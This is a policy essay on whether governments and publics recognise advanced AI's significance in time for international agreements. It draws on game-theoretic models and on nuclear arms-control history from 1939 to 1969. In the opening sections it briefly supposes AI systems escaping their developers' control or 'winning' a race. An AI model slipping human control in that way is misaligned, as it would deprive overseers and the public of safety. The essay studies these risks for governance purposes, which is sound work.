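# Whether governments and publics recognise the significance of advanced AI in time for international agreements

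## What it means for recognition to come in time

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a promise between governments to limit how they build or use AI systems, usually with a way to check that each complies. Governments have made such promises about nuclear tests, biological weapons and the gases that thin the ozone layer. No treaty yet limits the capability of the AI systems a country may build.

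A government will not bargain over a technology it thinks unimportant. By the time it changes its mind, its army, its companies and its hopes of outdoing a rival may all depend on that technology, and it would have to give up much more to accept limits. The prospects of an international agreement therefore depend partly on whether governments and publics grasp the significance of advanced AI before this dependence develops.

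Whether governments recognise the significance of advanced AI in time matters a great deal. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, list among the dangers a system that its developers cannot control, non-experts who use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers that ends in war. Countries that do not build advanced AI are exposed to these dangers too. The same report cites estimates that put the economic value of AI as high as $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year, so an unnecessary early agreement would also be costly. If governments reliably notice in time, diplomats can wait for events to persuade them, but if governments reliably notice late, somebody has to draft the rules and design the inspections before anyone in power asks for them.

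### The terms

Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work, and the systems that lead directly to them. The literature mostly uses two narrower terms. Abraham and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do the thinking now done by people in all, or at least most, work that matters to the economy or the armed forces. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) uses "advanced AI" to cover both.

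Recognition means that a government or public treats advanced AI as important enough to justify changing policy. Hearing about it or giving a speech on it is not enough. A fair test is whether a budget, a law or a long-held negotiating position has changed because of it.

A race occurs when rivals speed up development, or take more risk, because each fears that the other will succeed first. Two countries that spend heavily on AI for their hospitals without this fear are not racing. In *Against racing to AGI* (July 2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments invested little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between countries. They also warned that a state may start a race by acting as if one were inevitable.

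Verification lets each party check that the others are keeping an agreement, whereas enforcement makes cheating less attractive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to argue that an inspection must reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the inspected country. An inspector checking that nobody is training a forbidden model in a data centre may also see what the air force runs there. The problem is worst where military and civilian uses look alike and where the technology is used throughout the economy, so Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They are more hopeful about a ban on building superintelligence, because such a project would look different from ordinary civilian work and no economy depends on superintelligence until somebody builds it.

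### Who has to recognise what

Publics, officials and heads of government play different parts. The public can make restraint popular or punish a leader for making concessions, but it cannot sign an agreement. Officials draft agreements and fund research on inspections. They may see the problem years before their ministers do, but they cannot trade away a military advantage on their own authority. A head of government can, but has to consider elections. Roussel and colleagues argue that the four-year American presidential cycle encourages short-term decisions that contradict the country's long-term interest. They also concede that alarm among researchers and voters does not necessarily change policy.

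Each government must know that the other also recognises the danger. Suppose that Washington and Beijing, now in talks about AI, each conclude in private that uncontrolled AI would ruin them both. If Washington believes that Beijing has not reached this conclusion, it will expect Beijing to keep developing AI, and will do the same. Each must also know that the other knows it takes the danger seriously. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Abraham and colleagues make it a condition of any lasting restraint.

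The effect of recognition also depends on what a government recognises. It may see an advantage, believing that whoever leads in AI gains power over the others, or a shared danger, believing that unrestrained development could harm every side, including the leader. Greater recognition of the advantage can make an agreement less likely. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, clearly recognised that AI matters, and it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. Katzke and Futerman note that a state with no idea of what superintelligence might do for its military would have no motive to race for it.

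*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) separates three fears that a great power might have: losing the race, provoking a war by racing, and the AI itself winning. A government that fears only losing will speed up, while the other two fears give it a reason to talk. Most governments that think about the subject probably have all three fears, and what they do depends on the relative strength of each.

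Even a government that clearly sees the shared danger may still build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, so it decides to build.

### The timing condition

The window for agreement is the period in which the parties care enough to negotiate and none yet has too much to lose by restraint. Lead time is the time from recognition to an agreement in force, including the time to build verification. If R is the date of recognition, L the lead time and E the date when the window closes, recognition comes in time only if

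R + L < E

Suppose that governments need four years to negotiate an agreement and set up inspections, and that these must be in place by 2031. Governments must then recognise the significance of advanced AI by 2027, so recognition in 2028 would be a year late. R is the date when the last party whose consent is needed recognises that significance, so one slow government can make the agreement late even if the others recognised it early.

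Some evidence that early recognition matters comes from exercises in which people play governments and companies in an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) concludes that a good outcome is most likely if the players recognise the size of the problem early, spend years building trust, and only then agree treaties with rigorous verification. Real governments may behave differently, but if they also need years to build trust, recognition has to come years before a treaty.

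Several things can end the period in which an agreement is possible. A decisive test shows that the technology works, so the country that ran it now has something to give up, and its rival knows the technology can be built. Once the system is deployed, soldiers, firms and ministries rely on it, and inspecting it exposes much more of national life. As spending grows, more companies and agencies depend on the programme and will lobby to keep it. A country with a clear lead may see no reason to stop, or one that has fallen behind may refuse an agreement that would lock in its disadvantage.

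Recognition can also come too late because the technology has become impossible to verify. At present the most advanced systems need very large data centres, which are hard to hide. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many small sites, or if better algorithms cut the computing power required. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that enough such progress will eventually make big data centres unnecessary, though they leave open how long that will take. If they are right, this deadline is approaching regardless of whether diplomats pay attention.

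### How recognition changes the game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

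Abraham and colleagues apply this structure to two countries. Each either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first country to develop AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected damage from a riskier system. The illustrative values are A = 10, B = 2, x = ¼ and c = 1. Each cell lists Country 1's payoff first.

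| Prisoner's dilemma (c = 1) | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 does better by accelerating whatever Country 2 does. It gets 7 rather than 6 if Country 2 does not accelerate, and 5 rather than 3 if Country 2 does. The same is true for Country 2, so both accelerate and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if neither did. A promise not to accelerate does not help, because each country would break it even if it were certain the other would keep it. This reasoning underlies the common argument that if we don't build it, they will. *The AI race is not a prisoner’s dilemma*, a forum essay from August 2026, disputes that argument.

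Now raise c to 3 and leave everything else alone.

| Trust dilemma (c = 3) | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country now prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, since a payoff of 6 beats 5, but it still accelerates if it expects its rival to accelerate. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms describes it as a tension between risk and mutual benefit. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each country expects of the other.

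Accelerating alone brings a country an extra expected gain of (½ − x)(A − B), which is 2 in both tables, and a loss of c. If the gain is larger than the loss, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and if the loss is larger, they face a trust dilemma. Governments act on their beliefs, so c here is the loss they believe accelerating would bring. Recognising shared danger raises c and can move them from the prisoner's dilemma in the upper table to the trust dilemma in the lower one, though recognising advantage raises A − B and can move them back.

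The same arithmetic shows how much trust they need. Holding back is the better choice if the probability that the rival also holds back exceeds the gain divided by the cost. This threshold is two thirds in the lower table and would be one third with c at 6, but in the upper table no degree of confidence is enough. Katzke and Futerman argue on similar grounds that verification need not be close to perfect when both sides dread the race. A government that takes the danger more seriously can accept rougher inspections, which are presumably quicker to build, so stronger recognition may also shorten the lead time.

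Roussel and colleagues add a leader and a follower, in a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed. Racing in their model carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on expert surveys, and they measure the harm from a catastrophe against the value of a safe victory. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, a mutual pause becomes stable once that harm reaches about 1.6 times the value of winning. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold to about 0.8, because sprinting then improves a country's odds by less. If uncertainty is low and one country has a lead that gives it an 88% chance of victory, the leader will join a pause however great or small the harm, but the follower will refuse until the harm reaches about 3.6 times the value of winning, so in this model the follower is the obstacle to an agreement.

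Restraint also becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, even if nobody's beliefs change. Rivals who meet repeatedly can sustain restraint by threatening to retaliate, but Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI arrives once and ends the game. As long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the ordinary returns from steady development matter most in a country's decision. In the simplest version of their repeated game, each country fixes its pace in advance. With the payoffs from the upper table and a 5% chance of AGI arriving in each round, restraint holds if steady development earns about 0.05 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, it must earn 1 more, some twenty times as much.

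Free riding is a different problem, which appears when many countries are involved and doesn't depend on fear or envy. Suppose ten countries can each pay 3 towards a common safety scheme, and each payment brings a benefit of 1 to every country. A payment does 10 worth of good in total but leaves the country that makes it 2 worse off, so each country prefers to let the others pay. In AI, a free rider might be a country that enjoys the safety an agreement brings while hosting the data centres that the members have closed. No authority above states can make it join. Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), sees the lack of such an authority as the root of states' difficulty in reaching shared goals.

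These models deserve some suspicion. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, an older journal article, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from one game to the other by arguing for a series of changes to the payoffs, and a reader who rejects those arguments can keep the original payoffs. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and view of the risks, which excludes the case where one government understands the risks years before the other. That case may well be the most common.

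The models do show an uncomfortable link between the two kinds of recognition. In 2018 a research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford argued that the consequences of AI could plausibly dwarf other global concerns, and that scholars were paying them almost no attention. At such an early stage, nobody has much to give up by accepting restraint, but hardly anyone in power wants it. A display of what the technology can do is most likely to change their minds. But a system powerful enough to alarm political leaders is also powerful enough to be worth having, so the evidence that raises c tends to raise A − B as well.

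## The atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939 to 1952

In the first years of nuclear weapons, governments twice faced the problem of recognising a new weapon's significance in time for an international agreement. Between 1944 and 1946 scientists and officials tried to put the atomic bomb, which draws its energy from splitting heavy atoms, under international control before the Soviet Union had one. In 1952 a smaller group tried to stop the hydrogen bomb, which fuses light atoms and can be a thousand times as powerful, before anyone had tested it. Both attempts failed, for rather different reasons.

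### Before Hiroshima

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that it might make a bomb possible, and in 1939 he urged other physicists not to publish their results. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Katja Grace, who studied the episode in 2015, credits Szilard with limited or ambiguous success at best, as Hatz reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). Also in 1939, Szilard lobbied Washington to start a bomb programme because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. He had seen the danger sooner than almost anyone, but he could not restrain Hitler, so he helped to start a race to build the weapon.

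The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb, and to open talks on controlling the weapon. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr's memorandum of July 1944 called for a complete exchange of information, some guarantee of common security, and cooperation among scientists, but gave no details of inspections, stages or the disposal of weapons. Bohr came away from his meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made an impact, but Roosevelt had mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk. Churchill thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

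In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They proposed sharing scientific information with every country, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and having an international organisation carry out inspections. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that they also hoped the prospect of a hydrogen bomb, then only a theory, would persuade Stimson and Roosevelt to consider international control. Stimson and Roosevelt kept the bomb secret and held it in reserve as a diplomatic asset.

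In June 1945, a month before the first test, Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago warned in the Franck Report that the Soviet Union would have its own bomb within a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and make an international agreement harder to reach. Few of their colleagues opposed using the bomb.

Only a small circle heard these warnings. Nearly everyone else, including most members of Congress, learned of the bomb only when it destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, though an agreement would need their support. Zaidi and Dafoe blame secrecy for much of the delay in thinking seriously about control. Stimson had stated the problem clearly in April, but he and his colleagues were busy with the war against Japan and the settlement in Europe, and almost nobody else knew enough to do the work. Meanwhile, secrecy did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on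 the project, from passing information about the bomb to Moscow.

Secrecy also distorted the judgement of those who did know. From November 1945, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was relying partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so his critics could not examine his reasons. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviets could find enough ore, but security rules prevented them from arguing the point. President Harry Truman, who succeeded Roosevelt in April 1945, got his belief in a long American monopoly from Groves. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than four years after Groves began giving his estimate.

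American officials also overestimated the arsenal they would be giving up. A war plan of January 1946 assumed that the air force would have 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

### What public alarm achieved

After the bomb became public, scientists quickly formed campaign groups, and about thirty of them went to Washington between October and December 1945 to lobby politicians and talk to the press. Public pressure pushed Truman into endorsing international control before his secretary of state, James Byrnes, had tried to get anything from Moscow in return. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Bohr's private appeals in 1944 had no effect on policy.

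The public was less sure what it wanted. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. In October 67% wanted the great powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% supported control through the UN Security Council, which might have enforced such an agreement.

In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been seeking information about the bomb. Support for international control fell, and people worried more about guarding the "atomic secret". Scientists had been explaining for months that no such secret existed, since the basic science was public and the hard part was the industrial effort, but few people believed them. The public still thought the bomb tremendously important, but fear of losing an advantage had displaced fear of a shared danger.

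Scientists had little time to respond. In 1946 they gave far more attention to the fight in Congress over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home than to the plans for international control. Some officials had worked out that merely holding negotiations would satisfy voters, and that they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks collapsed. Public alarm had led the American and Soviet governments to negotiate, but neither had to offer terms the other could accept.

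### The plans of 1946

The American plans began with a memorandum by Vannevar Bush in November 1945. He proposed sharing basic science first, then setting up inspections while countries gradually exchanged information about their materials and factories, and last converting American bombs to peaceful uses. Officials argued about the order of these steps for the next year.

The most detailed plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, was largely the work of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. He and his fellow consultants thought inspections alone could never be enough. They wanted a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own all uranium and other raw material and to run every activity with a military use. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that if the agreement broke down, no country would be left with all of them.

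The plan also relied on "denatured" fuel for power stations that countries would run themselves. This fuel contained an additive meant to make it useless in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a capable country could remove the additive. Other scientists soon attacked the idea, and it never proved workable.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch rewrote it before presenting it. Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet response a few days later.

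| Plan (1946) | What it required | Order of steps | What the other side refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal (US, March) | A UN authority that owns all raw material and runs all dangerous activities | Creation of the authority, then disclosure and handover of facilities in stages, with American bombs last | No formal answer, since Baruch's version replaced it |
| Baruch (US, June) | A weaker authority, swift punishment of violators, no veto on atomic matters | Survey of Soviet resources, then further stages, with American bombs last | The early survey and the loss of the veto, while the US went on making bombs |
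| Gromyko (USSR, June) | A ban on making or using atomic weapons, with penalties under each country's own laws | Destruction of all bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect | American disarmament at the start |

Each side asked the other to take the dangerous step first. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. After the survey, the United States could have withdrawn, keeping the information and all its bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within months and then relied on a committee answerable to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

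Baruch objected most to the veto, though it hardly mattered. If a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. But he had told Americans that removing the veto was essential, so he had little room to compromise. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for his plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

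Zaidi and Dafoe judge that removing any one obstacle would have left others big enough to block an agreement. The inspections Washington needed would have shown it where to bomb the Soviet Union. The US army had shrunk, and American officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, he wanted no foreign inspectors, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have changed the result. They can imagine success only in a very different world, for instance if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, or if leaders had been radically more worried about a nuclear arms race.

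They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome, and that they know far more about American decisions than Soviet ones. They therefore put more weight on how people formed their beliefs and strategies than on the plans' failure.

Their verdict is convincing for 1946 but less secure for 1944, when the Soviet project was smaller and Stalin had not yet seen what the bomb could do. Hiroshima made the American public care about control, but it also made Stalin speed up his own programme, so the public recognised the bomb's significance at about the time the chance for agreement ended. An approach along Bohr's lines would have come a year earlier. It was never tried, though Stalin's dislike of inspectors might well have defeated it too.

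### The hydrogen bomb

Manhattan Project physicists were the people best placed to judge the hydrogen bomb, and they had discussed it since 1942, but their opinions kept changing. Galison and Bernstein show that Oppenheimer and the physicist Enrico Fermi supported work on it during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947, and opposed it again in October 1949, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test.

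That October the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the American agency in charge of nuclear weapons, all said they hoped nobody would develop the new bomb. Most of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred a pledge that other countries would be invited to join, and thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

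No one presented this option to Truman. The debate was secret, and the scientists obeyed an instruction to keep quiet while the hydrogen bomb's supporters lobbied the Pentagon and the White House. On 31 January 1950, three senior advisers recommended going ahead with the bomb. In a seven-minute meeting, Truman asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and approved the recommendation.

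At that point the United States would have given up very little by holding back, because nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. In November 1950 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that building a single one might mean giving up 100 to 150 ordinary atomic bombs, since both needed the same reactors. Then in March 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam proposed using an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel, rather than relying on heating it as earlier designs had. The weapon suddenly looked practical and fairly cheap, so the chance to hold back while giving up little was already shrinking well before any test. Hans Bethe, who had opposed the weapon but had always said he would help if the Russians might get there first, joined the work.

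In the spring of 1952 Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked a panel to study arms control with the Soviet Union. Its members included Oppenheimer, Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA. The U.S. Department of State's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on 6 May Bush suggested the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. He offered this only as an example of an agreement under which Soviet compliance could be checked without inspectors on Soviet soil.

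The panel also urged the government to postpone the first full-scale test, due that autumn, and to explore a ban on all such tests. No country could be confident of a working hydrogen bomb without exploding one, so a ban on tests would in practice be a ban on the weapon. A large explosion would scatter radioactive debris through the atmosphere, where other countries could detect it, as the Americans had detected the Soviet atomic test of 1949. Neither side would therefore have to open its territory, the requirement that had defeated the plans of 1946. But the United States had to propose the ban before its first test, because afterwards it would have a proven weapon and the Soviet Union would have to test to catch up.

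John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected at the May meeting. The United States had insisted for years that disclosure and verification must come first in any disarmament agreement, and a ban without inspectors would suggest that inspection was unnecessary. His objection shows how the earlier failure hindered the later attempt. The Americans had demanded inspections in 1946 because they could not otherwise trust a Soviet promise to build no bombs, and they now hesitated to drop that demand even where they could check a promise from outside the Soviet Union.

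Most of the government's advisers favoured the hydrogen bomb by 1952, and Acheson and the military leaders expected it to bring strategic and political power. Bush pressed Acheson in person to postpone the test, but Acheson would not try to change a plan with so much technical success and political support behind it. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952.

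### Was it a missed chance?

McGeorge Bundy, the panel's executive secretary and later President Kennedy's national security adviser, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that a chance had been missed. He was hardly a neutral witness, though his argument is mostly about 1949. He thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he had, building the hydrogen bomb or renouncing it unilaterally. The mistake, in Bundy's view, was that nobody developed Fermi and Rabi's idea into a mutual test ban and proposed it to Truman. Bundy noted that by 1982 an atmospheric test ban without inspectors had lasted almost twenty years.

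The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953, but it didn't test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955, twenty months after the United States tested its first one that a plane could carry. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet test before developing a hydrogen bomb and still kept up. Its much larger stock of ordinary atomic bombs would have protected it in the meantime. So if the Soviet Union had signed a ban and then cheated, the United States would have had time to respond.

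The case that a mutual ban on the hydrogen bomb was possible is weakest on the Soviet side. Soviet work on the weapon followed quickly on the atomic test of 1949, and Bundy found no sign that anyone there hesitated. He did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban, or that a ban would have lasted. He thought York was right about the technology but wrong about the politics, because no president could have survived politically if the Soviets had made a breakthrough after the United States alone had renounced the hydrogen bomb. A mutual ban would have given a president some political protection, though perhaps not enough in 1950, when critics were already attacking Truman and Acheson as soft on communism.

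Galison and Bernstein are more cautious than Bundy. They agree that the panel found no support in Washington and that the twenty-month gap gave York some evidence for his view. But they decline to explore what would have happened if the United States had held back.

"Missed chance" is a fair description if it means that the American government never made the Soviet Union a low-risk offer. The Soviets would probably have refused, but a refusal would have meant a short delay for the United States and some embarrassment over its position on inspections. Late 1949 was the better time to make the offer, because the hydrogen bomb might still have proved impossible and the first test was three years away. By the spring of 1952, the test was about six months away, and the panel was asking officials to give up a weapon they now expected to work.

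### How far the comparison with AI carries

Zaidi and Dafoe studied this history for lessons about AI, but they list many reasons for caution in applying them. Several differences between the two cases suggest that governments will recognise the danger of AI later than that of the bomb. Anyone could understand what had happened to Hiroshima, whereas AI accidents are harder to picture and may sound far-fetched, and governments may have to act before any comparable disaster occurs. The Second World War had also just ended, so people were unusually willing to consider radical changes in how states deal with one another.

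Other differences suggest that the opportunity for an agreement on AI will end sooner. Private companies develop most AI, which already matters to the economy, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, when its economic value was unclear. Extra nuclear weapons are also of little use once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack, which gives rivals a natural point at which to stop building them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point for AI.

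Verification also looks harder for AI. The 1952 panel could rely on the fact that every country needed a test explosion before it could trust its weapon, and that no country could hide one. A company can train and test an AI system without producing any signal that instruments in other countries could detect.

A few of the differences are more encouraging. Knowledge of AI is more widespread than knowledge of the bomb was in 1944, so one official would find it harder to control the debate as Groves did. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) also thought that today's great powers knew more about each other and had less sharply opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did. And some of the causes of failure in 1946, such as Stalin's character and the struggle over Eastern Europe, were specific to that period.

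Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI, argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. In her view, it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what will not work, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since the US government once seriously considered handing its most powerful weapon to the UN. She adds that working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also instructive. This defence is a little too easy, because it counts both similarities and differences in the comparison's favour. Her review also included only works that used the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, and their authors had presumably already decided the comparison was worth making.

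The lessons that do not depend on the physics are more reliable. In one of the works Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that a rival will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. The 1946 dispute over the order of the stages supports this view. Under the American plans, the United States would have kept its weapons until the last stage, while the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory near the beginning. Any country that is behind in AI would have the same reason to refuse such terms.

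## Test bans, multiple warheads and biological weapons, 1954 to 1972

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could check the ban without inspectors, much as the American panel had hoped in 1952, when it wanted to delay the first hydrogen bomb test. By 1963, though, all three had hydrogen bombs. Governments also reached agreements in these years on Antarctica, outer space and biological weapons. They failed to ban missiles with several separately aimed warheads, although American officials had predicted the consequences and knew how to check a ban.

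### Four agreements

Dating a first alarm is partly a matter of judgement. The periods in the table start from an American proposal to put Antarctica under international rule, the fallout from the Castle Bravo bomb test, the launch of Sputnik, and a British proposal for a separate treaty on biological weapons.

| Treaty | First alarm to signature | Had the activity begun? | Who stood to lose | How to check |
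|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 1948 to December 1959, about 11 years | Some military expeditions, but no nuclear weapons | Seven countries with territorial claims, which the treaty froze | Inspectors may go anywhere at any time |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | March 1954 to August 1963, over 9 years | Yes, with more than 400 explosions | Countries still developing a bomb, chiefly France and China | Instruments outside the testing country |
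| Outer Space Treaty | October 1957 to January 1967, over 9 years | No bombs in orbit | Hardly anyone, since missiles did the same job | Tracking of satellites and other intelligence |
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 to April 1972, under 4 years | Yes, with stockpiles | Few governments thought they were losing much | No inspections |

Argentina, Britain and Chile claimed overlapping parts of Antarctica, and in 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party. President Eisenhower invited eleven other countries to negotiate in May 1958, and all twelve signed a treaty nineteen months later. The Soviet Union refused foreign inspectors at home but accepted them in Antarctica, where it had few secrets to protect.

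Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954, was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Within weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. A test ban treaty still took nine years, largely because the tremors from an underground explosion resemble those from a small earthquake, and telling them apart could require inspections on site. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. That July the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban and finished the text in under two weeks. The two powers then carried out more than a thousand tests underground.

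Shared danger may not fully explain such treaties. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because they feared those challenges could lead to war between them. The test ban fits his account, because the two countries had the most test data and gave up little, while France and China, which needed to test in the open air, refused to sign.

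The Outer Space Treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit but does not provide for satellite inspections. American intelligence had concluded in 1966 that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide an orbiting bomb.

The Biological Weapons Convention took the least time, partly because it left out verification. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, since the United States could rely on nuclear ones. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Leaving out verification makes an agreement quicker to reach, but the agreement may then restrain only the countries that would have stopped anyway.

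Two of the four treaties, on Antarctica and space, were preventive arms control, as was the later ban on blinding lasers. Governments may have been willing to act early because they saw little use for the weapons. An orbiting bomb, for example, was expensive and less accurate than a missile. Early action may therefore not be the reason these agreements succeeded. A weapon that armed forces badly wanted would be a better test of whether acting early works.

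### What multiple warheads changed

The first long-range missiles each carried a single warhead. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, releases several warheads in turn, each aimed at a different target. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based largely on American archives, traces the American programme to a decision by President Johnson in January 1965. MIRVs were a cheap way to add warheads without building more missiles, and they could overwhelm the anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) that the Soviet Union was installing around Moscow to intercept incoming warheads.

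Multiple warheads also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 missiles and has none left, while its victim still has 500. With three warheads per missile, it can attack all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. In a crisis, each side then has a reason to fire before it loses its own missiles.

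*Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977) reports that American scientists had made this argument by 1962. By 1969 the argument was somewhat weaker for the United States, because missiles on submarines, which an enemy could hardly find, made up 29% of its long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union had more to fear because its share at sea was only 14%.

A ban on flight tests would have been fairly easy to monitor. No commander would trust a MIRV that had never flown, and both countries tested long-range missiles over known ranges. American radars and satellites could detect a Soviet launch, and ships and aircraft near the landing area could observe the descending warheads.

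Once a missile was in its silo, nobody outside could tell how many warheads it carried. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, told a Senate subcommittee in 1970 that inspectors would have to look inside the part of the missile that held the warheads or X-ray it at close range, and to arrive before anyone could replace the contents. He thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly refuse such inspections and doubted that the United States would accept them. This made the argument for acting early stronger than usual. A ban on tests could stop the weapon from becoming usable, but a ban after deployment seemed to require inspections that neither side would allow.

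Opponents of a test ban had one fair technical point. The Soviet Union had tested its largest missile, the SS-9, with three warheads that it could not aim separately, and a MIRV test with the warheads close together might look much the same. To avoid this problem, Potter proposed banning all flight tests with multiple warheads.

### The ban that nobody negotiated

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, revealed MIRVs to the public in September 1967. The United States first flight-tested them on 16 August 1968, shortly before talks with Moscow on limiting strategic weapons were due to begin. Days later the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not start. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official who worked on the preparations, believed Johnson would have been prepared to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and ABMs.

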